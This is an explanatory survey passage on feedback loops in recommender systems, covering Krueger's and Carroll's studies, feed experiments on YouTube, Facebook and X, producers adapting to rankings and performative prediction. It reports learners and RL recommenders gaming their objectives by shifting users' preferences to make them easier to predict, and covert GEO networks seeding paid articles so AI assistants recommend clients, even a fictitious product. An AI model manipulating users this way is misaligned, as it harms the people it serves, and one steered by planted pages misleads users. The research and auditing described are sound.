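In most of these models, the recommender changes people as a side effect, and its training doesn't reward it for doing so. Krueger and colleagues asked when training would. They call an incentive to change users present if changing them would improve the system's score, and revealed if training can lead the system to act on it. When a model learns only from the accuracy of each separate prediction, the incentive is present but hidden, because training doesn't reward the model for making users easier to predict next month.

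Krueger and colleagues built two very small tests to find out which training procedures keep a learner's incentive to change its own environment hidden. In one, the learner guesses two random numbers that average zero and is scored by squared error. Guessing zero for both minimizes the expected error at the current step. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the expected error now and reduces error later. The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's by 1, so a learner that maximizes only its current reward should defect.

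Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, a common technique that trains many copies of a model in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed. A copy that happened to guess above 0.5 had an easier problem afterwards, scored well at the next comparison and was then copied. No copy had to plan this, because selection on results was enough. Q-learning, a standard learning method, sometimes failed even without a population. In three of five runs it cooperated on 80 to 90 per cent of moves, even though the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards.

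The next experiment simulated a news service with several types of reader and article. Showing a topic in the top position always increased that reader type's interest in it, and readers who disliked the top article came back less often. Some shift was therefore certain with any recommender, and the experiment measured how much population-based training added. In 20 paired trials with 20 learners each, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, and both the readers' interests and the mix of readers changed faster. The readership usually collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. At the same level of accuracy, population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and less when it was below.

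More importantly, the learners always had the same goal, predicting clicks, and only the procedure for choosing among them differed. A company that keeps whichever version of its recommender performed best over several weeks might likewise favour versions that changed their users, though the paper doesn't test this. As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two small tests but did not work in the news simulation.

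Companies increasingly train recommenders with reinforcement learning, which maximises reward summed over many steps, so a system can earn more reward by moving users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed estimating this influence before release. They trained a model on logs of what people saw and chose to infer each person's changing preferences, then used it to predict how those preferences would change under a new recommender. They had to assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices.

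To judge which changes are acceptable without defining good changes, the method compares a user's predicted preferences with the preferences the user started with and those the user would have developed under random recommendations. It then uses these two sets of reference preferences to score the items that people chose under the new recommender. If the items score well by the preferences the recommender produced but badly by the reference preferences, the recommender has probably shifted people's preferences toward what it recommends.

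In simulation, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning reached an engagement of 7.49 when judged by users' preferences at the time, against 5.71 for one that looked only one step ahead. Judged by the users' starting preferences, the same choices scored −0.08 and 1.99 respectively. The long-term recommender had led users to engage with things that were worth nothing to them by their original tastes. When Carroll and colleagues added the two reference scores to its objective, its engagement was 5.28 and its score by the starting preferences was 6.21. They describe the loss of engagement as slight, but a company would lose 30 per cent compared with the unrestricted system and about 8 per cent compared with the one-step system.

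The long-term systems ranked the same when the researchers used preferences inferred from logs instead of the true preferences, which are unavailable in practice. But the inferred preferences overrated the harmful system. One unrestricted recommender had an estimated combined score of 7.17, while its true score was 3.36. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation to reward manipulation, by making choices more predictable in some regions of taste than in others. Random recommendation is also a questionable stand-in for how people's interests would develop if left alone, because in the model by Jiang and colleagues it shifts interests too, only more slowly.

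### What people are shown in practice

The theory predicts that recommendations will narrow or become more extreme over time and that people will change as a result. Researchers can look for both effects in real services. Jiang and colleagues cite Nguyen and colleagues (2014), who found in MovieLens data that both the films recommended to users and the films they engaged with became less varied. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but the pattern isn't enough to identify one, because people may narrow their choices anyway, as the simulated shoppers in the previous section did even when they ignored the recommender.

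Much of the evidence on extremity concerns YouTube, where many people fear a "rabbit hole" that leads from ordinary videos to ever more radical ones. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the audits, which record recommendations without access to the algorithm. Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than 330,000 videos from 349 channels and tracked nearly 6 million commenters. People who commented on moderately fringe channels were more likely to comment later on "alt-right" ones. But comment data can't be used to separate the algorithm's influence from the commenters' own choices, and the audit found no direct recommendations from mainstream media to alt-right channels.

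Other audits removed the user's choices from the process. Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that YouTube steered right-wing users to ideologically extreme content, although extremity rose only a little along a chain of recommendations. Brown and colleagues had real people log in and follow a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second suggestion, through more than 20 recommendations. They found that the slant of the recommendations correlated modestly with a person's ideology and that everyone's recommendations leaned centre-right. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real users and found that once an account switched to moderate videos, its recommendations quickly stopped reflecting an extremist history.

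That last finding is stronger evidence against the rabbit hole than the others. A degenerate loop needs a system that keeps returning people to what they liked before, and here a few different choices were enough to undo the effect of earlier ones. Liu and colleagues also report that, in the recommendations they collected themselves, extreme videos led on average to slightly more moderate ones. All of this evidence comes from after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 in response to criticism, so an earlier version may have behaved differently.

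In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied the whole population of adult Facebook users in the United States. They worked with the company, which supplied the data and an internal classifier of users' political leanings. In the summer of 2020, the median user got 50.4 per cent of the content in their feed from friends, pages and groups of the same political leaning and 14.7 per cent from the opposite side. About one user in five got more than three quarters from like-minded sources. Only about 7 per cent of what the median user saw was about politics. Friends are like-minded offline too, so these figures don't show how much the ranking contributed.

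### Experiments that changed the feed

Only an experiment can show whether a different selection of content would have changed people. Nyhan and colleagues moved like-minded sources lower in some users' Facebook feeds before and after the 2020 election. Liu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube's interface, filled it with real videos on gun control or the minimum wage, and varied the recommendations. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) worked without the involvement of X, formerly Twitter, and paid people to use either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one.

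Some effects in the table are in standard deviations (s.d.), which measure how widely people differ from one another. An effect of 0.12 s.d. would move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile.

| Experiment | People | Length | Change | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 Facebook users | 3 months, 2020 | Like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent of views | None detected on 8 measures; effects of 0.12 s.d. or more excluded |
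| Liu and colleagues, studies 1 to 3 | About 2,500 in each study | One session, about 23 minutes | Three of four recommendations from the side of the last video, instead of two | Mostly none; two shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | 1,206 X users | 7 weeks, 2023 | From chronological to algorithmic feed | 0.12 s.d. more conservative on policy and current events |
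| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | 3,759 X users | 7 weeks, 2023 | From algorithmic to chronological feed | 0.02 s.d., not distinguishable from zero |

In a fourth study, Liu and colleagues assigned people to sequences of videos instead of letting them choose. The sequences either stayed equally extreme or became more so, to imitate a rabbit hole. Across all four studies, with 8,883 people in total, they detected no polarisation from more partisan recommendations.

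The slanted recommendations changed what people watched only a little. In the first three YouTube studies, they raised the share of like-minded videos that people chose by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Each person chose at most four videos, so the increase was at most about a quarter of a video per liberal and half a video per conservative. The videos themselves could change opinions. Moderates who started with a conservative video ended up with different views from moderates who started with a liberal one, and the difference was two or three times the smallest effect that the studies could reliably detect. It is safer to conclude that the extra slant changed too little of what people watched to shift their opinions than that videos don't persuade.

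On Facebook, the average participant saw 143 posts a day from like-minded sources in the control group and 92 in the treatment group. If about 7 per cent of the missing posts were political, the share for the median user, the treatment removed three or four political posts a day. Nyhan and colleagues deliberately included posts about other subjects in the treatment, reasoning that these can also signal political identity.

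Their data offer weak evidence about the sign of k. Treated users reacted to a larger proportion of the like-minded posts they still saw, with comments and shares per view rising by 0.13 s.d. They also saw more posts from the other side and reacted to a smaller proportion of them. If seeing agreeable posts makes people want more of them, three months with fewer such posts should have lowered the reaction rate, or at least not raised it. The result looks more like people wanting agreeable posts more when they see fewer. But Facebook's ranking may have kept only the most appealing like-minded posts in view, which would raise the rate without any change in users.

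The X experiment differs from the others because the researchers could switch the algorithm on as well as off. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithmic one were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president positively. The algorithmic feed contained more conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1 against 14.6 per cent) and fewer posts from news organisations (11.3 against 26.7 per cent).

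Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lack of an effect from switching the algorithm off to the accounts people follow. The algorithm suggested accounts, and some users followed them. Among users who had switched the algorithm on, 11.7 per cent followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who had not. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so users keep seeing those posts after the algorithm is off. The chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm on contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had kept it off.

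This influence lasts, but it differs from the loop in the theory. The algorithm moved opinion in one direction, towards the content it favoured, whereas in the model by Jiang and colleagues, users move further in whichever direction they already leaned. On X, the effect came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Neither hostility between the parties' supporters nor party identification changed. The researchers surveyed attitudes only once after the experiment began, so they can't say whether opinions were still changing after seven weeks.

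### Two readings of small effects

These results may mean that the fear was overstated. Nyhan and colleagues argue that their findings contradict popular accounts that blame social media echo chambers for the problems of American democracy, and Liu and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about the claim that YouTube radicalises people en masse. Their explanations are plausible: politics is a small part of what people see online, online content is a small part of what they learn about politics, and persuasion is difficult, especially during a presidential campaign.

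Guess and colleagues (2023) got a similar result when they replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones during the 2020 election. Gauthier and colleagues report that the switch changed the mix of political content considerably but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. The YouTube session was also not especially short for research of this kind. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of persuasion experiments in one leading journal and found a median exposure of 101 seconds, and some of those brief exposures had strong effects.

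The other reading is that short experiments on people who have used a service for years cannot detect slow change. Both groups in the Facebook experiment had the same long history, and the treatment tested whether three months with fewer like-minded posts would reverse its effects. In the simulations by Jiang and colleagues, a user's interest in an item changes only when the user sees it, so removing the item leaves the interest where it was. Under that rule, an experiment that only removes content would find no effect even if the content had caused all of the harm. The asymmetry on X is what one would expect if real feeds work in a similar way. Nyhan and colleagues say that their design cannot capture cumulative effects over years. They also say that a decrease in like-minded content may reduce polarisation less than an increase would raise it, and they avoided testing an increase for ethical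 reasons.

Small effects might also add up. The smallest change in hostility between party supporters that the Facebook experiment could reliably detect was 0.019 s.d. A change of that size every three months would add up to 0.38 s.d. in five years, which is substantial. But this assumes that each effect lasts, and the effects of persuasion often fade. Nyhan and colleagues also tested whether the effects differed between people who had joined Facebook earlier and later, and found no difference. This is some evidence against slow accumulation, though weak, because the test only measured the response to removing content.

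The experiment on X does not show which of the two readings is correct. Its participants already used the platform, and since the algorithmic feed is the default, many of those on the chronological feed had presumably used the algorithmic one before. They had also chosen the chronological feed, and people who make that choice may react differently to the algorithm. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control. In its statement on the study, the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than party identity, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

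Together, the experiments suggest that recommenders are unlikely to cause rapid mass radicalisation, at least on the versions of these services that researchers have tested. They are much weaker evidence against a slow drift. They also measured attitudes towards parties and policies, while the theory concerns interest in items, and a person can become much more interested in political videos without changing sides. A direct test would randomly assign new users to different recommenders and track their choices for several years. Nyhan and colleagues call for longer experiments and for experiments on new users.

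Even that test would miss any effect of ranking on what people write, because posts written to suit the ranking can reach both groups in an experiment, like the sports editor's extra football stories. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) notes that the study by Guess and colleagues could not detect such an effect. It also reports that users felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets selected by an engagement-based ranking than after reading tweets in chronological order.

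## Producers who adapt their content to the ranking

Publishers, video makers, shops and political parties make more of whatever the ranking favours. They can do this without knowing how the ranking works. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reviews contests in which people or AI agents competed to write the top-ranked document. The less successful competitors tended to copy whoever was winning.

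### The exposure game

Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, describe this competition with a model they call an exposure game. As in matrix factorisation, a list of numbers c stands for each reader and a list s for each item. Every item's list has length 1, because otherwise a producer could win simply by inflating the numbers. Each of n producers chooses one item, and the recommender shows producer i's item to reader c with probability

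p_i(c) = exp(c · s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(c · s_j / τ)

The temperature τ controls how widely the recommender spreads its showings. When τ is close to 0, the best-matching item gets nearly all of them, and when τ is very large, every item gets about the same number. A producer's payoff is p_i(c) averaged over all readers. The payoffs add up to 1, so a producer can gain attention only if others lose it. A pure Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per producer, in which no producer can raise their payoff by changing only their own choice.

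Suppose a news app has 1,000 readers, of whom 600 want football and 400 want politics. Two writers each produce one article on one of these subjects. The app shows readers the article on their subject, and picks at random if both articles are on the same subject. A writer's audience is then:

| | Other writer covers football | Other writer covers politics |
|---|---|---|
| Cover football | 500 | 600 |
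| Cover politics | 400 | 500 |

Each writer gets more readers by covering football, whatever the other does, so both cover football and the politics readers get football stories. The same would happen with 510 football readers and 490 politics readers.

This result depends on readers looking at whatever the app shows them. If politics readers close the app when it has nothing on politics, two football writers share only 600 readers. Each gets 300, and either could get 400 by switching to politics, so each audience ends up with its own writer. Both writers cover football only if its audience is more than twice the size of the politics audience. With 700 and 300 readers, for example, each writer gets 350 by sharing football and would get only 300 by switching to politics. This version is close to *PPA-Game* (2024), in which creators choose among topics and divide the payoff of a topic they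 share. Hron and colleagues list the fixed pool of attention as one of their model's limitations. That assumption probably suits a feed that people scroll out of habit better than a newspaper whose readers can cancel.

In the full game, producers can also blend subjects. If there are two producers, no negative numbers and a τ above 0, the only possible pure equilibrium is for both to make the same item, aimed at the average reader. In the app, this item, perhaps an article about public money for stadiums, would score 0.83 with football readers and 0.55 with politics readers.

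There may be no pure equilibrium at all. Suppose three equal audiences have these preferences, with the favourite subject first:

- football, politics, celebrities
- politics, celebrities, football
- celebrities, football, politics

Two of the three audiences then prefer football to politics, two prefer politics to celebrities, and two prefer celebrities to football. Whatever one writer covers, the other can take two thirds of the readers by choosing the right subject, which gives the first writer a reason to switch. The articles on offer could keep changing even if readers' tastes stay the same. Hron and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists if producers can randomise or divide their output among several kinds of item. In this example, each writer would devote a third of their articles to each subject at equilibrium.

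### How exploration changes the incentives

In the exposure game, exploration discourages niche content, even though it gives neglected items a chance to be seen. Hron and colleagues represent more exploration by a higher τ and prove that, once τ is high enough, it is an approximate equilibrium for every producer to make the same item for the average reader, meaning that a producer who makes something else gains almost nothing.

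The reason is easiest to see with three writers on the app, assuming again that readers look at whatever they are shown. Let an article on a reader's own subject be E times as likely to appear as an article on the other subject, so that more exploration means a smaller E. If two writers cover football and the third covers politics, the third gets this share of all attention:

0.4 · E/(E + 2) + 0.6 · 1/(2E + 1)

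Covering football like the others would bring the third writer a third. Politics brings the same share at E = 4. With little exploration, say E = 10, politics brings 36 per cent, so the writer covers it. With more exploration, at E = 2, politics brings 32 per cent and the writer is better off with football, because the extra random showings lose a politics writer more among politics readers than they gain among football readers.

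To see whether this happens with realistic tastes, Hron and colleagues trained recommenders on film ratings from 943 MovieLens users and listening records from 13,698 Last.fm users, then let 10 or 100 simulated producers adjust their items step by step. On both datasets, the producers converged on a single item at the highest temperature tested. At lower temperatures they spread out, though small groups sometimes converged. On MovieLens, where 71 per cent of users were men, recommenders that represented each user with 50 numbers created stronger incentives to target men than those that used only three.

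The model isn't a fair test of exploration as a whole. Its recommender is fixed and has nothing left to learn, so it gets none of the intended benefit of exploration. The temperature also covers other reasons attention spreads, such as users scrolling past the first item. Exploration that gave extra showings only to new or niche items would probably reward their producers.

### Facebook's 2018 change to its feed

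Real producers know less than the ones in the model and often care about more than reach. Their response to a ranking change is probably best documented for Facebook's decision in January 2018 to rank posts by the "meaningful social interactions" they were likely to prompt. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used internal company documents to report on the results in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Facebook gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30, and applied multipliers that depended on how the people involved were connected.

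In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook by email. A BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts on self-care and animals struggled to get attention. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform." According to the data firm Comscore, traffic in the first half of 2018 was 13 per cent lower than in the previous six months at BuzzFeed and 46 per cent lower at the news site Breitbart. These figures measure lost reach and don't show whether publishers changed what they made. Hagey and Horwitz point out that BuzzFeed had an interest in opposing any change that hurt its distribution.

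Two Facebook researchers wrote in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from evenly split between positive and negative to 80 per cent negative, explicitly because of the algorithm. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. According to CBS News' *European political parties complained*, the internal report said that major parties felt the change to the algorithm had forced them to "skew negative" and led them into more extreme policy positions.

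Outside checks support only part of this account. A Washington Post article carried by Stars and Stripes (2021) reports an independent analysis that found negative posts by the main Polish parties were more likely to get many shares after 2018. But Dominik Batorski, founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, found that the opposition party Civic Platform had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and that the governing party, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. His data covered only official pages, and much of the parties' online campaigning happened elsewhere. The reward for negative posts seems to have risen, but the evidence that parties responded consists mainly of what they told Facebook. Evidence from a study of American local parties, described in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers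 say*, is also limited. Total shares of Republican posts doubled relative to Democratic ones in early 2019, which the researchers thought the ranking might explain, but shares don't show whether the parties changed what they wrote.

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He cited research showing that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. In a fuller statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, the company said the change was meant to favour posts that start conversations between family and friends. Neither reply addresses the parties' narrower complaint that the ranking had changed what they posted. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to addressing it when he told the Journal that people will exploit any optimisation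 to some extent and that Facebook had a team working on the problem.

In spring 2020, Facebook stopped boosting civic and health posts for the comments and shares it expected them to attract as people passed them on. According to an internal memo, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change if it meant a material loss of interactions. By October 2020, Facebook had also cut the weight of an angry reaction from 5 to 0.

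### Pages written for AI answer systems

AI assistants that search the web also direct attention by picking a few pages to read and cite. Writing pages to win those citations, or to get a brand named in the answer, is called generative engine optimisation (GEO). Deccan Herald's *Chatbot marketing* reports that Stacy Simpson, marketing chief of the health software company Athenahealth, found in late 2024 that chatbots left the company out of their suggestions and drew on pages that were years out of date. Companies with this problem now publish a lot of specific information for chatbots to use, and concentrate on sites such as Reddit and LinkedIn, which chatbots seem to rely on.

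Some of this work is covert. Tang, Wang and colleagues (*GEOHunter*, 2026) ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese GEO vendor. From the accounts that published the articles, the researchers traced a network of 1,985 accounts with 466,357 apparently paid articles on three platforms. The accounts present themselves as news outlets or experts, but the median account on the video platform Bilibili has 9 followers, so its articles can hardly be meant for regular readers. Between 2024 and 2025, listicles (articles that rank products in a category) grew from 16 to 57 per cent of the paid articles on the network's main Bilibili accounts.

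The network's choice of format matches what AI systems cite. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) analyses 149,912 citations and finds that listicles are the most cited type of article. The systems may favour listicles, or they may cite them often because the web now contains so many. In either case, vendors who copy whatever gets cited would publish listicles.

Tang and colleagues also put buyers' questions to nine assistants. Of the cited pages they could retrieve, 4.5 per cent came from the network if they counted only pages by known accounts, and 20 per cent if they counted every page that named the client. The questions covered products that the network promotes, so the share across all answers must be much lower. On eight of the assistants, 52 per cent of answers named the network's client, compared with 68 per cent for a leading brand in the same category. They treat this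 as an association, since they can't tell how often the assistants would have named the clients without the articles.

Experiments with invented subjects give better evidence of cause, because no other page could have led to the citations. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), researchers published between 1 and 20 articles on each of six made-up topics and questioned ten AI search systems. The topic with 20 articles got about five times as many citations as the topic with one, though ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of the articles. Each number of articles was tested on only one topic, so the increase could partly reflect differences between topics. In March 2026, a Chinese consumer-rights broadcast showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days, so producers can apparently respond much faster than newsrooms reassign reporters.

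Much of the advice sold to publishers seems to do little, though. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) studied 468,037 citations in answers to commercial questions. Across websites, pages with a block of frequently asked questions got 18.1 per cent more citations than pages without one, because frequently cited websites use such blocks more often. Within the same website, pages with a block got 3.4 per cent fewer citations, a difference that could be due to chance. Matching users' questions closely did matter within a website. A page whose best paragraph matched one standard deviation better got 15.5 per cent more citations. The network's listicles, whose titles are buyers' questions, fit this pattern.

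Any advantage also shrinks as others copy the method. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave language models fixed sets of documents, some rewritten with popular GEO methods such as adding statistics or using a more authoritative tone. Most methods hardly changed how early the model cited a document, while moving the document up the search results helped much more. The average gain fell as more of the documents used the same method. As in the exposure game, one document can move up only if another moves down.

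### Why recorded items can't reveal the response

Offline evaluation re-ranks items from a log, and those items exist partly because an earlier ranking made them worth producing. Suppose the app with three writers has run at E = 10, so its log contains two football articles and one on politics. Politics readers see the politics article 83 per cent of the time. The engineers consider lowering E to 2 to explore more, and test this on the log. The test correctly calculates that, with the logged articles, politics readers would see the politics article 50 per cent of the time. But after the release, the politics writer switches to football and the figure falls to zero.

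The log is accurate, and a longer one from the same period would give the same wrong forecast. *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems* (Krauth, 2022) notes that most research on recommenders still relies on a fixed test set, in the hope that better scores on it will carry over to the live system. Tests of AI answer systems on stored pages have the same problem. Pages collected before the listicle boom can show whether a system is easily misled by pages from that time, but not what pages people will write once the system is popular.

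Producers' adaptation is also hard to measure in live tests. Hron and colleagues point out that a platform can't easily assign producers to separate groups without cutting each producer off from part of its audience, and that producers take time to adapt. Facebook's tests in August 2018 found that the new ranking had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users, but they tracked only what users did and didn't cover what parties and publishers chose to post.

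Hron and colleagues propose auditing a ranking before release by simulating how producers would respond to it, in effect treating their adaptation as a case of performative prediction. Such an audit would detect the politics writer's switch. But the exposure game describes items only by numbers learned from past behaviour, so it can predict that producers will crowd into a subject, though not that they will invent a new format.

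## Performative prediction and repeated retraining

An audit that simulates how producers adapt needs a rule that gives their response to every ranking the engineers might choose. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) built a general theory around such a rule in *Performative Prediction*. The theory applies to producers who chase a ranking and users whose tastes change, as well as to loans, traffic and policing. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), the word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where "I apologise" is a performative utterance because the speaker apologises by saying it.

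### The map from a model to its data

Perdomo and colleagues write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and z for one piece of data, usually inputs x and an outcome y. The distribution map D assigns to each θ a distribution D(θ), which is the distribution of the data that appears once the model with those parameters is in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes D(θ) is the same for every θ.

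The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on one piece of data. The performative risk is the average loss (E stands for the average) on the data that the model itself causes:

PR(θ) = E_{z ~ D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ)

The parameters θ appear twice because changing the model changes both its predictions and the data they are tested against. Offline evaluation measures only the effect of the changed predictions, because the logged data came from whichever model was running at the time.

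Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining. In the idealised version, called repeated risk minimization, engineers collect data while the current model θ_t is in use and then pick the model with the lowest average loss on that data:

θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{z ~ D(θ_t)} ℓ(z; θ)

A performatively stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged, because no other model has a lower loss on the data the stable model causes. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. A stable model need not be optimal, because another model could have a lower loss on the different data it would cause if deployed. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is much easier to check than optimality. Engineers can deploy one model and see whether retraining changes it, but to confirm that a model is optimal they would need to know how every other model would do on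 the data it would cause.

### A coin that responds to predictions

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. An input X is either +1 or −1, and the outcome Y is either 1 or 0. The model predicts that Y is 1 with probability ½ + θX, and its loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the bias that exists without any model and ε is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome.

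In a recommender, let X = +1 stand for readers who follow football, X = −1 for readers who don't, and Y = 1 for a click on a football story. A story with a higher predicted click rate gets a better position, which brings it more clicks.

If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, a model with θ = 0 predicts a 50 per cent click rate for everyone, but football followers click 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training on this data gives θ = 0.2, which predicts 70 per cent for them. Once this model is in use, however, their click rate rises to 74 per cent. The next retraining therefore gives θ = 0.24, and in general θ_{t+1} = 0.2 + 0.2θ_t. Starting from θ = 0, repeated retraining gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248, 0.2496 and so on, approaching μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the prediction and the click rate are both 75 per cent.

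The performative risk in this example is ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², or 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ². It is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333.

| Model | θ | Predicted click rate, football followers | Actual click rate | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary solution | 0.200 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.1940 |
| Stable model | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal model | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

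The optimal model has the lowest risk even though its predictions are further from the true rates than the other two models' predictions. Risk is the randomness in the clicks, p(1 − p) for a click rate p, plus the squared gap between the predicted and actual rates. The stable model has no gap, so its risk is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The optimal model exaggerates, which adds 0.0044 for the gap but raises the click rate to 76.7 per cent, where the randomness is only 0.1789, so its risk is 0.1833.

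The optimal model gains by making readers easier to predict, which Krueger and colleagues consider a form of cheating. Repeated retraining doesn't achieve this gain. If engineers deployed the optimal model and retrained on the resulting data, θ would become 0.267, and further rounds would return it to 0.25. The optimal model is optimal only in prediction error, and readers might well prefer the stable one.

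Predictions can also reduce the outcome they predict, as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicts a jam. With ε = −0.2, retraining gives 0.200, 0.160, 0.168, overshooting by less each time until it settles at 0.167. The optimal value is 0.143, because a lower prediction reduces the outcome less.

### When retraining settles

In the coin example, each retraining removes four fifths of the remaining distance to the stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which depends on three constants:

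- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes. The condition is W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for any two models. W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, counted as the amount of probability moved times the distance.
- The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. If β is small, a shift in the data has little effect on which model is best.
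- The strong convexity γ is the least curvature that the loss has in θ. If the loss curves steeply upward on all sides of its lowest point, a shift in the data can't move that point far.

In the coin example, raising θ by 0.1 changes 2 per cent of the outcomes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The earth mover's distance is therefore 0.02, which is 0.2 × 0.1, so the coin's ε is exactly its sensitivity.

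If engineers start from two different models and retrain each once, the new models are at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the old ones. If ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, and repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so the threshold for ε is 1 and the factor is 0.2. Cutting the distance to a hundredth then takes 3 rounds, compared with 44 for a factor of 0.9.

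Without a limit on sensitivity, there may be no stable model. Suppose an app predicts the chance that a road will be congested, and drivers take the road only if that chance is below one half. If the app predicts 0, everyone takes the road and it jams. Retraining on that data gives a prediction of 1, so everyone stays away, and the next retraining gives 0 again. The predictions alternate forever, although a constant prediction of one half would have the lowest performative risk.

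Repeated retraining can also fail to converge when the loss is not strongly convex. Perdomo and colleagues construct a problem with a linear loss in which retraining moves the model's parameter back and forth between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the data respond to the model. The model at 0 is stable, but retraining reaches it only by starting there.

Retraining can converge even above the threshold. The theorem guarantees convergence below γ/β, and the counterexamples show only that retraining fails on some problems above it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that scores 18,357 loan applicants from a public dataset. Applicants could alter three of their ten recorded traits, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. When the traits were hard to alter, retraining converged in a few rounds, and when they were easy to alter, it diverged. They also tried updating the model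 by one small step per round, which has a stricter condition for guaranteed convergence. None of the sensitivities they tested met that condition, but the model still converged at the smaller ones.

### Convergence to the worst model

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showed in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that retraining can converge to the model with the highest performative risk, so engineers may be wrong to take convergence as a sign that the model is good. Perdomo and colleagues had given some support for that inference by proving that stable and optimal models lie within 2L_zε/γ of each other, where L_z limits how fast the loss changes with the data. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* also showed that this distance can be too large to guarantee anything.

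Their example can be retold with a newspaper. Let θ, between 0 and 1, be how fully the paper covers local politics, and suppose readers' interest is 0.7θ, because people care more about subjects they read about. The paper's net gain is θ times that interest, minus a cost of θ²/2. With full coverage (θ = 1), interest is 0.7 and the net gain is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

An engineer who treats the measured interest of 0.7 as fixed will calculate that the best coverage is 0.7. Cutting coverage to 0.7 lowers interest to 0.49, so the next calculation gives 0.49, and the one after that gives 0.343. Each cut looks like an improvement when judged by the latest data, but the actual gain falls from 0.2 to 0.098 and then to 0.048. Coverage shrinks toward zero, which is the only stable point and the worst choice available.

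In this example β and γ are both 1, so the sensitivity of 0.7 is below the convergence threshold of γ/β = 1. Between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining still converges, but the stable model can be the worst one. Miller and colleagues prove that below γ/(2β), under a further condition on how the data shift, the performative risk is convex. Any local minimum is then also the global one, so engineers can find the optimal model by trying small changes and keeping those that help. For some simple kinds of shift, the risk can be convex no matter how strongly the data respond.

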